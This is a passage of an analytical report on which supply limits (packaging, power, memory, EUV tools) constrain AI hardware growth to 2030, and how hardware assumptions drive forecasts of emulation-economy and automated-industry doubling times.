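Patel gives the order in which the limits bind as packaging, then power and data centers, then chips. CNAS dates the early stages partly with data from Patel's firm, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) uses separate estimates of what each chip designer consumed, but it covers only chip components, not power.

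| Period | CNAS | Epoch AI | Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | – | – |
| 2024 | Power | Packaging, late in the year | – |
| 2025 | Power | Packaging, then HBM | – |
| 2026 | Logic and memory | HBM | Clean rooms for new fabs |
| 2027 | – | HBM | Clean rooms for new fabs |
| 2028–2030 | – | – | EUV tools |

The rows up to 2026 largely describe shortages that companies have already met, and the last two are forecasts.

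The evidence that memory was the binding limit in 2025 is stronger than the evidence that power was. The four designers used almost all the HBM that factories made in the second half of the year, which would have been very unlikely if power had been the only limit. The evidence for power is mostly company statements, which differ. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their tightest limit had moved from power to chips. Each company has its own contracts for chips, buildings and electricity, so each can face a different bottleneck.

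By 2026 the signs of a chip shortage were clearer. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3 nm lines went from running at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of the year, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Patel says Google had to fill some of its data centers with Nvidia chips because it could not get enough of its own TPUs.

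This fits the small model fairly well. Packaging and data centers had to expand almost from scratch, while AI companies could at first get wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers. Nvidia has since become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so there is much less capacity left to take from other buyers.

Patel forecasts that EUV tools will be the binding limit by 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, since ASML already expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, though faster tools could delay the limit. Memory may also remain a limit that long, because SK Hynix's chief executive thinks the memory shortage could continue until 2030.

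### China and the United States

China has plenty of electricity but few advanced chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge expansion of power supply could help it narrow the gap with the United States. US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying many of the best chips, as well as high-bandwidth memory and the machines that make advanced chips. Comparing the two countries gives some idea of how far abundant power can make up for scarce chips.

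Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its power from satellite images and its chips from Huawei's sales. The paper puts its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The table compares Horinger with Colossus 2, using the power figure from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

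| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 113,000 | 440,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1.1 million |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.9 kW |

Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but 18% of its power. Cheap, plentiful electricity lets Huawei run less efficient chips, but it does not fix the shortage of chips. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

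The tightest limit on Huawei is also shifting. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories make more of it. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

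Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chip supply does not explain all of that gap, because American companies have also spent far more. But Chinese buyers have resorted to smuggling, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

### Who pays for the hardware

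Money can bind as well. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expected in October to make capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Forecasts for 2027 range more widely, partly because they count different companies:

| Forecaster | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Largest US cloud companies | $770 billion | Over $1 trillion |
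| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies worldwide | about $920 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | Six US companies, including SpaceX | – | Over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

The first row comes from Bogaart and colleagues. The second comes from 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026), and its 2026 figure is calculated from the article's growth rate of 30%. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce, a market research firm, raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%.

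These companies used to pay for expansion from their profits. S&P expects the six it covers to invest more than their operations bring in, in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029, according to 新浪网's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). They will have to use savings, borrow or sell shares, so growth will depend more on investors' confidence. In the second half of 2025, shares in Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave fell because investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for what it had ordered. Patel says suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months, until it raised more money.

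Patel gives an example of how revenue might support this spending. Anthropic adds $60 billion of yearly revenue and needs about $40 billion of computing a year to serve it, or four gigawatts rented at $10 billion each. Each gigawatt brings in $15 billion of revenue a year. It costs $50 billion to build, and the rent would cover that in five years, before interest and running costs.

If $900 billion of the spending in 2027 went to AI at the same cost per gigawatt, it would buy 18 gigawatts. Users would have to pay $180 billion a year more in rent, which at Anthropic's ratio requires $270 billion a year of extra revenue. That is a lot, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold annually. Another year of that growth would add $120 billion a year to Anthropic's spending alone. The investment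 makes sense if such growth continues, but it could lose a great deal of money if the growth stops.

In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans doubts that AI developers will keep the power to charge high prices. He argues that a single use, software development, caused the shortage in the first half of 2026, and that at least a trillion dollars' worth of new data centers is coming.

### Why suppliers hold back

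Chipmakers' caution comes partly from the pandemic, when customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers to make sure they got enough. Manufacturers expanded to meet these orders and then lost money when real demand turned out to be smaller. Memory makers have fared worst. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three today.

TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as AI spending rose sharply. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC also reserves capacity for customers with steadier orders, such as Apple, even if they pay less.

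Small amounts of caution compound along the supply chain. If each of four successive suppliers plans for 80% of the growth its customer requests, the last one plans for 41% (0.8^4) of the growth AI developers wanted.

Buyers can change this by taking on some of the risk. Epoch AI reports that major customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV tools in them. TSMC has also become more willing to invest. In January 2026 it planned to invest up to $56 billion that year, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and it has since raised that figure.

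### Demand for tokens

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them from a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is based on how many tokens Google processed and on an outside estimate of about 5 billion tokens a second for all providers. Both had grown roughly tenfold in a year.

Epoch AI also estimated that if everyone who programs with AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With long contexts, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million a second.

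Token counts exaggerate the growth in demand for hardware, because they rise when companies cut prices or switch to smaller models. Rents are better evidence. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, including its purchase, and Patel has seen AI developers agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for chips that were already two years old. Rents for old chips normally fall as better ones arrive, so their rise suggests that demand was outgrowing supply in early 2026, though it does not show by how much.

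### How much hardware by 2030

The following estimates run from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. They start from a stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counted 15 million in January 2026, and 2.7-fold growth over the year would add about 25 million. The estimates assume that people still do most of the building, that nothing stops Taiwan's fabs, and that owners retire no chips.

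| Case | Growth of yearly additions | Added in 2030 (millions) | Stock at end of 2030 (millions) | Growth of stock | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending levels off | 1.7-fold in 2027, then 1.3-fold a year | 99 | 310 | 8-fold | 16 months |
| Memory limits growth | 1.9-fold a year | 330 | 680 | 17-fold | 12 months |
| Recent trend continues | 2.5-fold a year | 980 | 1,630 | 41-fold | 9 months |

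**Spending levels off.** Investment rises 30% in 2027, as Morgan Stanley expects, and then stays flat because revenue falls short of expectations. Computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, its long-run rate, so the amount of computing power added each year still grows by about a third.

**Memory limits growth.** DRAM output grows 25% a year, slightly faster than now because new fabs open, and AI's share of it rises from half to three quarters. AI's annual memory supply then grows 3.7-fold by 2030, or 1.38-fold a year. If a gigawatt of hardware still needs as much memory as it does today and computing per watt improves 40% a year, the computing power added each year grows about 1.9-fold annually.

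If the recent trend continued with the same gain in efficiency, the gigawatts added each year would have to rise tenfold by 2030, from 20 to 200 in the United States alone. Patel estimates that this would take every EUV tool in the world. Even if AI used all the DRAM, total DRAM output would have to grow 50% a year, unless designers used less memory per gigawatt. If cloud companies' total investment grew in step with spending on chips, it would reach $7.6–12 trillion in 2030, compared with $2.5–4.1 trillion in the middle case.

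The middle case seems most likely, and the third looks like an upper limit unless automation increases a lot. A slump in AI investment could push growth below the first case.

In the middle case, the computing power added each year grows thirteenfold from 2026 to 2030, but the memory added each year grows less than fourfold. The capacity to run emulations at the level of spiking neurons would grow only as fast as the memory.

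## Hardware assumptions in forecasts of emulation economies

The hardware estimates for 2030 assume that people still do most of the building. Forecasts of emulation economies assume instead that digital minds can do almost any job, including those in fabs and power plants. These forecasts range from growth little faster than today's to an economy that doubles every month, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about hardware.

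### Hanson's 2001 growth model

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson added machine workers to a standard model of economic growth. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, writes output as

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, from factories to education, and A is the general level of technology. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hanson sets α to 0.25, β to 0.5 and γ to 0.02. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%.

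Labour can come from humans or from machines that can do any human job, such as emulations. A machine worker costs the same as an ordinary computer, and nothing in the model determines that price. Hanson simply assumes that it halves every two years. At first a machine worker would cost more than it could earn, so nobody builds one. Once the price is low enough, investors build as many as they can profitably employ, and growth settles at

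g(Y) = (g(A) + (α + γ) × p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Here p, the rate at which computers get cheaper, is 34.7% a year if prices halve every two years. With general technology improving 1% a year, the economy grows at (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23, or 45% a year, and doubles every 18 months. Before automation, the same model gives growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling every 16 years.

Falling computer prices account for about 41 of the 45 percentage points of growth after automation. If those prices stopped falling, growth would return to its pre-automation rate of 4.3%, however many jobs machines could do. Growth is close to the rate at which computing improves because the model multiplies that rate by 0.27 / 0.23, which happens to be close to 1. When Hanson makes the three exponents 20% larger, the multiplier rises above 4 and the doubling time falls below six months.

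The result depends less on exactly how fast prices fall. The doubling time would be 16 months if prices halved every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI estimates they did from 2023 to 2025, and about 23 months if they halved every 2.5 years, the long-run rate.

A bigger problem is that computer prices in the model fall on a fixed schedule regardless of demand, so a shortage like the one that tripled memory prices cannot happen. Hanson also tries a version in which computers get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Growth then becomes extremely sensitive to automation. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Hanson treats the version with a fixed price decline as the conservative one.

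In both versions, new capital is ready immediately and never wears out. The number of machines grows about 80% a year, which is the growth rate of output plus the rate at which prices fall, so it doubles every ten months. If fabs take three years to reach production, keeping up that pace requires about ten times as much fab capacity under construction as in operation.

Sales of AI computing power already double slightly faster than that, but partly because manufacturers have diverted wafers and memory from phones and PCs. In Hanson's model, machines do most of the work, so there is no larger industry left to divert them from.

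### The Age of Em

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world in which emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Hanson writes in the introduction that this world's economy "might double roughly every month or so, or even faster". In the book, growth comes more from adding ems than from innovation. Today, extra machines are of limited use without more people to run them, and people take decades to raise and train. Factories could make the hardware for ems as quickly as they make other machines, so labour would no longer run short.

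The 2001 model depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. The book's forecast depends mainly on factories making more of them, so how fast factories can expand matters much more.

Hanson supports the monthly doubling with a pattern in economic history and with an estimate of how fast factories can reproduce themselves.

The number of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years and the number of farmers about every 1,000 years. The industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 67-fold with industry. If another jump of similar size followed, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

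Hanson gives different ranges for how quickly the economy would double. The book's opening chapters give "every few weeks or months", but a later passage gives one week to one month. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, also gives one week to one month, starting from 60-fold to 250-fold jumps in the growth rate. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those numbers gives three weeks to three months, which fits the range in the opening chapters but not the shorter one.

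This is weak evidence, as Hanson acknowledges, because it rests on two jumps that nobody understands well. The 2001 paper cites an earlier projection from the same kind of data, with a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Nothing like that had happened by late 2026, though Hanson had warned that the uncertainty was large. The pattern also isn't based on hardware, so it cannot show whether chip supply could keep up.

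The economic mechanisms in Hanson's 2008 article do not obviously lead to an economy that doubles in a month. He estimates that making workers as fast as they are needed could double or quadruple the growth rate. Falling computer prices would raise it further, as would faster innovation as more people use and study computers, but he does not estimate by how much. The 60-fold to 250-fold increase comes from the historical pattern.

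In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months, and he uses one month in the rest of the book. He reasons from 3D printers, some of which can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long to make, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this argument in a critical 2016 review for Econlib.

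A printer can't make its own motors or electronics, which depend on long supply chains. A wafer of advanced processors spends ten to fifteen weeks in the fab, two or three times as long as the slower estimate for a whole printer. That doesn't include the time to build the fab or the machines inside it. A printer also uses plastic and electricity from other plants, and a self-reproducing economy would have to double those plants as well.

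Hanson does consider that emulations must pay for hardware, energy, cooling, buildings and communication lines. He expects them to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, a far larger share than AI companies spend today. In his em cities, pipes for cooling and transport take up about half the volume, and buildings go up quickly from standard modules. He also expects manufacturers to make equipment less durable, since a ten-year lifespan adds little if the economy doubles every month. But neither argument for the monthly doubling includes the time it takes to build a fab or a power plant.

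### Caplan's objection

Caplan calls the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" and thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it, with zoning alone perhaps being enough. Even the most welcoming governments have many rules, he argues, and natural resources and good locations would run short. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In a later summary on Econlib, he predicts that the economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

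Hanson replies in his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that a sceptic could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Bottlenecks probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He says *The Age of Em* is about what happens after the bottlenecks to emulation are overcome. He adds that a city or nation that could dominate the world by removing them would have a strong reason to do so.

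Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that repeated doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more of them. Even if someone invents emulations, Caplan considers one in a million a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling. He also thinks Hanson applies growth theory to a situation it wasn't meant for, and predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree.

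In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson notes that Caplan seems to accept that standard models can predict far faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers, and that growth has twice jumped more than fifty-fold. The two still disagree about whether physical and political obstacles would be overcome in time.

Two readers pressed Caplan on the physical obstacles. Elias Hakansson pointed out that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and connected real estate, and thought these could reasonably double every month. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked which part of the infrastructure could not double in a year whatever the technology. Caplan's review has no specific answer, which weakens the case against annual doubling, and CoWoS packaging capacity has already doubled annually for two years. The case against monthly doubling is stronger because chipmaking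 is a specific bottleneck, which Caplan left out.

### What a monthly doubling would demand of chipmakers

Once there were no more software improvements or idle machines to draw on, hardware capacity would have to double every month for the number of emulations to do so. Even if plants took only two years to build, the capacity under construction would have to be 17 million times the working capacity, which is impossible, as calculated earlier.

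Monthly doubling would soon fail for lack of EUV tools. In the first month, ASML would have to double the 250 to 300 installed tools, which would take about four years at its 2026 delivery rate. After twelve doublings, fabs would need about a million tools.

Even with enough fabs and tools, the economy would become five to eleven times as large while each wafer was being processed, so fabs would have to start five to eleven times as many wafers each month as they finished.

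Power would run short within months, because seven doublings would take the computing equipment in AI data centers from about 33 gigawatts to 4,200, more than the world's average electricity use of 3,400 gigawatts.

Sunlight could in principle power the early growth Hanson forecasts for an em economy, but it would be hard to build the equipment to capture enough of it within a year or two. Carl Shulman says in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that people use about 10^13 watts and that sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere carries about 2 × 10^17. Hanson thinks the em economy might double ten times in its first year or two. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would reach 10^16 watts, about 5% of that sunlight.

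Faster thinking would speed up the planning of a fab but not the physical steps of making chips. Hanson's typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so a month feels like 83 years, but depositing a film or etching a wafer would take as long as before. Hanson agrees that faster minds alone would not speed up growth much. Doubling the economy every month therefore requires new ways of making chips and power equipment, with plants that can be built in weeks.

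### Erdil and Besiroglu's stock of digital workers

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could push economic growth above 30% a year, doubling output every 2.6 years or less. One of their arguments relies only on adding workers. It assumes that technology does not progress, hardware prices stay constant, and doubling both workers and capital doubles output.

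The economy invests a share s of its output. Some of this pays for AI workers, which cost c each, and the rest for other capital. Using US figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, with labour's exponent at 0.7, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c, the hardware cost per digital worker, at about $15,000, based on the price of an H100 GPU and Carlsmith's estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that cost, explosive growth requires the economy to invest at least 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done. If a worker needed ten times as much computing, which is still within Carlsmith's plausible range, c would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then look unlikely at 2023 prices.

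The $15,000 figure is the chip's lifetime cost divided by three years of work, so it is closer to the cost of a year's computing than to the price of the equipment, which the equation requires. Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt and the efficiency of Colossus 2 imply a price of about $33,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power equipment. If each worker needed one H100-equivalent, the economy would have to invest about 35% of its output. That is high, but East Asian countries have saved as much. Current language models need much less hardware per instance, which would lower the required share.

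Enough B300 chips to hold one emulation at the level of spiking neurons would cost about $2 billion. Bringing that down to $15,000 would take 17 halvings, or more than 40 years at one halving every 2.5 years. An argument that assumes a price of $15,000 therefore works much better for AI workers designed from scratch than for emulations, unless emulations turn out to need far less memory.

Erdil and Besiroglu also test whether slow construction would undermine their result. They spread the effect of each investment over several years and find only slightly slower growth. A gradual delay like this slows growth less than the wait for a fab, which makes nothing until it opens. At 30% annual growth and an average delay of three years, investment has to be about 1.8 times as high as it would be without a delay if its effects arrive gradually, and 2.2 times as high if they arrive all at once after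 three years. With monthly doubling, the same two delays would require 26 times and 69 billion times as much investment. Their test therefore supports a forecast of 30% annual growth but not one of monthly doubling.

They acknowledge that their calculation ignores how demand would affect the price of computing and leaves out the cost of robots. They also estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-level workers, fewer than the US labour force. Manufacturers would have to expand that stock of hardware several times before digital workers outnumbered human ones, and a rush for chips could raise prices just when the model holds them constant.

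Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and list energy, land and regulation among the possible obstacles. By April 2025 they were more confident about the growth, though they expected the AI to take a long time to arrive. According to the description of their podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they are convinced that the economy will eventually double every year or two.

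### Shulman's payback times

Shulman comes closer than the others to describing how an automated industry would build itself. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, he first estimated how quickly the hardware would earn back its price. Skilled workers in rich countries often earn $100 an hour, so a $30,000 chip that did such work around the clock would pay for itself in 300 hours, less than two weeks. A $50,000 robot that produced a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year would take some months.

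These payback times depend on wages staying high while the number of digital workers grows very quickly. In Hanson's 2001 model, wages fall as fast as computer prices once machines do most jobs. Chips also currently rent for far less than $100 an hour. Even at $2.40 an hour, the high end for an H100, the rent takes about 17 months to cover the price of a $30,000 chip. Rents could rise if AI came to do all of a skilled professional's work, but only until chips became plentiful.

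Shulman recognises that the time machines take to earn back their price would differ from the time they take to physically reproduce themselves, and estimates the physical side separately. At first, people would do the manual work, following instructions from AI through headsets and phones. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman calculates that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. An industry ten times that size could make ten billion a year, so human manual labour would soon matter little.

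Doubling everything in a year would make capital more expensive. A company that now spreads the cost of a factory over ten years would have to recover most of it in the first, which would raise the capital cost of each product about tenfold. Shulman expects cheaper production at larger scale, free cognitive labour and better designs to make up for this. The number of robots would then double in less than a year, and later in months. He points to fruit flies and algae, which multiply much faster, as evidence that physics allows even shorter doubling times. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also suggests that physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

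The tenfold increase accounts for the cost of replacing long-lived factories but not the delay before new ones start producing. A fab that takes three years to reach production can't contribute to a doubling that has to happen this year, however much its owner spends. The car comparison also covers the robots' mass but not their chips, which a car plant cannot make.

Shulman says that if progress in chip design stopped, fabs could make the same chips for many years, and ASML's suppliers could move from tiny batches to mass production. He thinks this might cut the cost of chips about tenfold, after which electricity would set a floor on the cost of running them.

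A year later, the 80,000 Hours interviewer objected that fabs take many years to build. Shulman answered that TSMC and ASML expand much more slowly than they physically could because they fear demand will fall and struggle to train enough staff. He said AI could supply expert skills at every step, keep the whole supply chain running day and night, and choose designs that are quick to build even if they are less efficient over ten years.

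This fits ASML's later decision to raise its plans once orders were secure. But Shulman's examples of rapid expansion are companies that grew 30% or 50% a year, doubling every 2.6 or 1.7 years. To bring the doubling time down to months, AI would have to make construction and machine assembly several times faster, and Shulman doesn't estimate how long a fab would then take to build. He accepts that a sceptic who thought manufacturing was already near its limits could argue for doubling times of one, two or four years.

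### The forecasts compared

The table gives each author's doubling time for the economy, except for Shulman's, which is for robots.

| Forecast | Doubling time | Hardware assumption | Chip plants and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2001 | 18 months, or under 6 with larger exponents | Computer prices halve every two years; new capital is ready at once and never wears out | Taken for granted; plants are part of general capital |
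| Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | A week to a month | Computing keeps getting cheaper, and faster as use grows | Taken for granted |
| Hanson, 2016 | About a month | Factories can copy themselves in weeks to months | Energy and cooling counted as running costs; construction times taken for granted |
| Caplan on Econlib, 2016 | Never as short as a year | Resources, locations and rules hold growth back | Not modelled; general bottlenecks only |
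| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | 2.6 years or less | $15,000 per worker at constant prices; at least 20% of output invested | Not modelled separately; electricity is part of the cost per worker, and a general delay stands in for construction |
| Shulman on the Dwarkesh Podcast, 2023 | Under a year, then months | Scale and AI skills offset a tenfold rise in capital costs | Discussed but not modelled; electricity sets a floor on running costs |

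## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself with today's methods

Industry can reproduce itself if its mines, mills, factories, power plants and robots together make everything they use. No single machine has to make copies of itself. Excavators dig ore, mills turn the ore into steel, and machine shops cut the steel into parts for new excavators, mills and machine tools. In a 2025 research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect many kinds of machine in many factories to reproduce collectively, and they doubt that individual robots will ever build themselves.

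Today's industry makes most of its own equipment, but not its workers. If AI and robots could do every job, factories could make the workers too, and growth would depend on how quickly equipment could produce more equipment.

A stage that is slow to reproduce would hold back such an economy less than a shortage of memory or power holds back AI hardware today. Over many doublings, planners can put a larger share of all machines into the slow stage until it keeps up with the rest. The slow stage still lowers growth, because it ties up capital that could be used elsewhere.

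### Two rough estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimated in two ways how soon robots and other machines could double with current physical technology and plentiful AI labour.

Forethought first compared the value that US manufacturing added in 2022 (its sales minus the goods and services it bought), which was $2.6 trillion, with the capital it used, which was $5.4 trillion. Forethought gives both figures in billions but must mean trillions. Commerce Department data reproduced by Opportimes (2026) put value added at $2.65 trillion, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a copy of official statistics, lists $2.8 trillion of capital for makers of nondurable goods alone.

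If all that value took the form of new equipment, manufacturing would match its existing capital in 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar adjust this figure because complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour makes up about half the cost of production. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time by another factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to about a year or less.

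The two-year figure does not include compounding. If new machines started producing immediately, capital would grow at 2.6 / 5.4 = 48% a year and double in 17 months.

The average for all manufacturing is also a reasonable guide to heavy industry. Dividing the 2025 value added in Thomas's *Annual Report on the U.S. Manufacturing Economy* by CEIC's 2023 capital figures gives $0.38 of value added per dollar of capital for primary metals, $0.41 for machinery and $0.59 for motor vehicles. A bigger problem is that the estimate leaves out everything outside manufacturing. Mining alone had $2.1 trillion of capital in 2023, about eight times as much as primary metals.

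Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They think the true doubling time would be longer. An industry that doubled every year would face the tenfold rise in capital costs that Shulman also calculated, and a five-month doubling would require building new factories in weeks. Both problems ease at a doubling time of one to two years. Free AI labour might then halve the cost of the robot, which again gives a doubling time of about a year.

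Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method, and rightly, since it depends on human wages rather than on what physically goes into making a robot. The first method gives a year only because it assumes a gain from AI management, and without that gain it gives one and a half to two years. They also waver a little, giving "on the order of a year" in the body of their note but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

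### The Von Neumann growth rate

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, includes the whole supply chain. Its calculation starts from an *input-output table*, which lists what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how many dollars of ore and electricity go into each dollar of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 and was off by only a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

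In an economy where nobody consumes anything, each industry's output has three uses. Other industries use some of it up, some replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x = A × x + D × x + g × C × x

where x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. The table A gives the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output, C the capital it needs per dollar of yearly output, and D the capital that wears out each year. The *Von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest steady growth an economy can sustain if it reinvests all its output, which here means the largest g that satisfies the equation with every output positive. The name comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann (1971), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, a reprint of a much older paper, describes an economy that makes its goods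 mainly from each other, in processes that can run in a circle.

In a simplified economy with only two sectors, one makes machines and the other makes materials. Machines wear out at 10% a year.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Machine sector | Materials sector |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines needed | $1 | $2 |

Suppose the machine and materials sectors each have $100 billion of machines. The machine sector can make $100 billion of machines a year, which uses up $40 billion of materials. The materials sector makes $50 billion of materials a year and uses up $10 billion of them, which leaves the $40 billion that the machine sector needs. Of the new machines, $20 billion replace worn-out ones. The other $80 billion increase the stock from $200 billion to $280 billion, so growth is 80 / 200 = 0.4 a year, and the economy doubles in 0.693 / 0.4 = 1.7 years.

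Growth depends heavily on how the machines are split between the machine and materials sectors. If the machine sector had $150 billion of them and the materials sector only $50 billion, there would be enough materials for just $50 billion of new machines, and growth would drop to 0.15. The opposite split would also reduce growth to 0.15, because the machine sector would be too small.

With two sectors, a little trial and error finds the best mix. With hundreds, a computer rearranges the equation as

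(I − A − D)⁻¹ × C × x = (1/g) × x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The tables on the left multiply every entry of x by the same number, 1/g. Mathematicians call such a number an eigenvalue and the list x its eigenvector. In the example the eigenvalue is 2.5, which gives g = 0.4, and the eigenvector is two dollars of machines for each dollar of materials. A standard theorem guarantees that only one mix has positive output in every sector, and that mix gives the fastest growth.

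### Results for the United States

Binder applied this to 398 sectors in the US tables for 2017, the latest detailed set. These sectors use about $34 trillion of capital, including $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants. Binder also added two sectors that make robots and run data centers, to include the cost of replacing human workers.

How fast the economy can grow depends on how many hours its plants run. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency if they worked around the clock but still stopped for maintenance. Binder uses their answers for one case and, for a second, assumes the theoretical maximum, with every plant running all 168 hours of the week. The table gives annual growth rates, and each row includes one more cost than the row above.

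| | Plants run as now | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing priced in | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all these costs | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

Binder expects a real robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could service machines faster than people do. The 168-hour case is probably too optimistic. For mining, it assumes that equipment now runs 46 hours a week, the average employee's working week. Many mines and most oil wells already run day and night, so they have far fewer idle hours to use. Machines may also wear out faster when they run longer, which would lower the 168-hour rate by 9 percentage points and the emergency rate by 2.5.

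Robots and computing have surprisingly little effect on how fast an automated economy could double. A $30,000 robot that works without a break replaces about four full-time employees and pays for itself in roughly six weeks. The economy still takes more than a year to double because robots make up only 1.4% of its output and data centers 0.5%, and most of the effort goes into reproducing everything else. Construction rises from 5% of output today to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

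### Mines and energy

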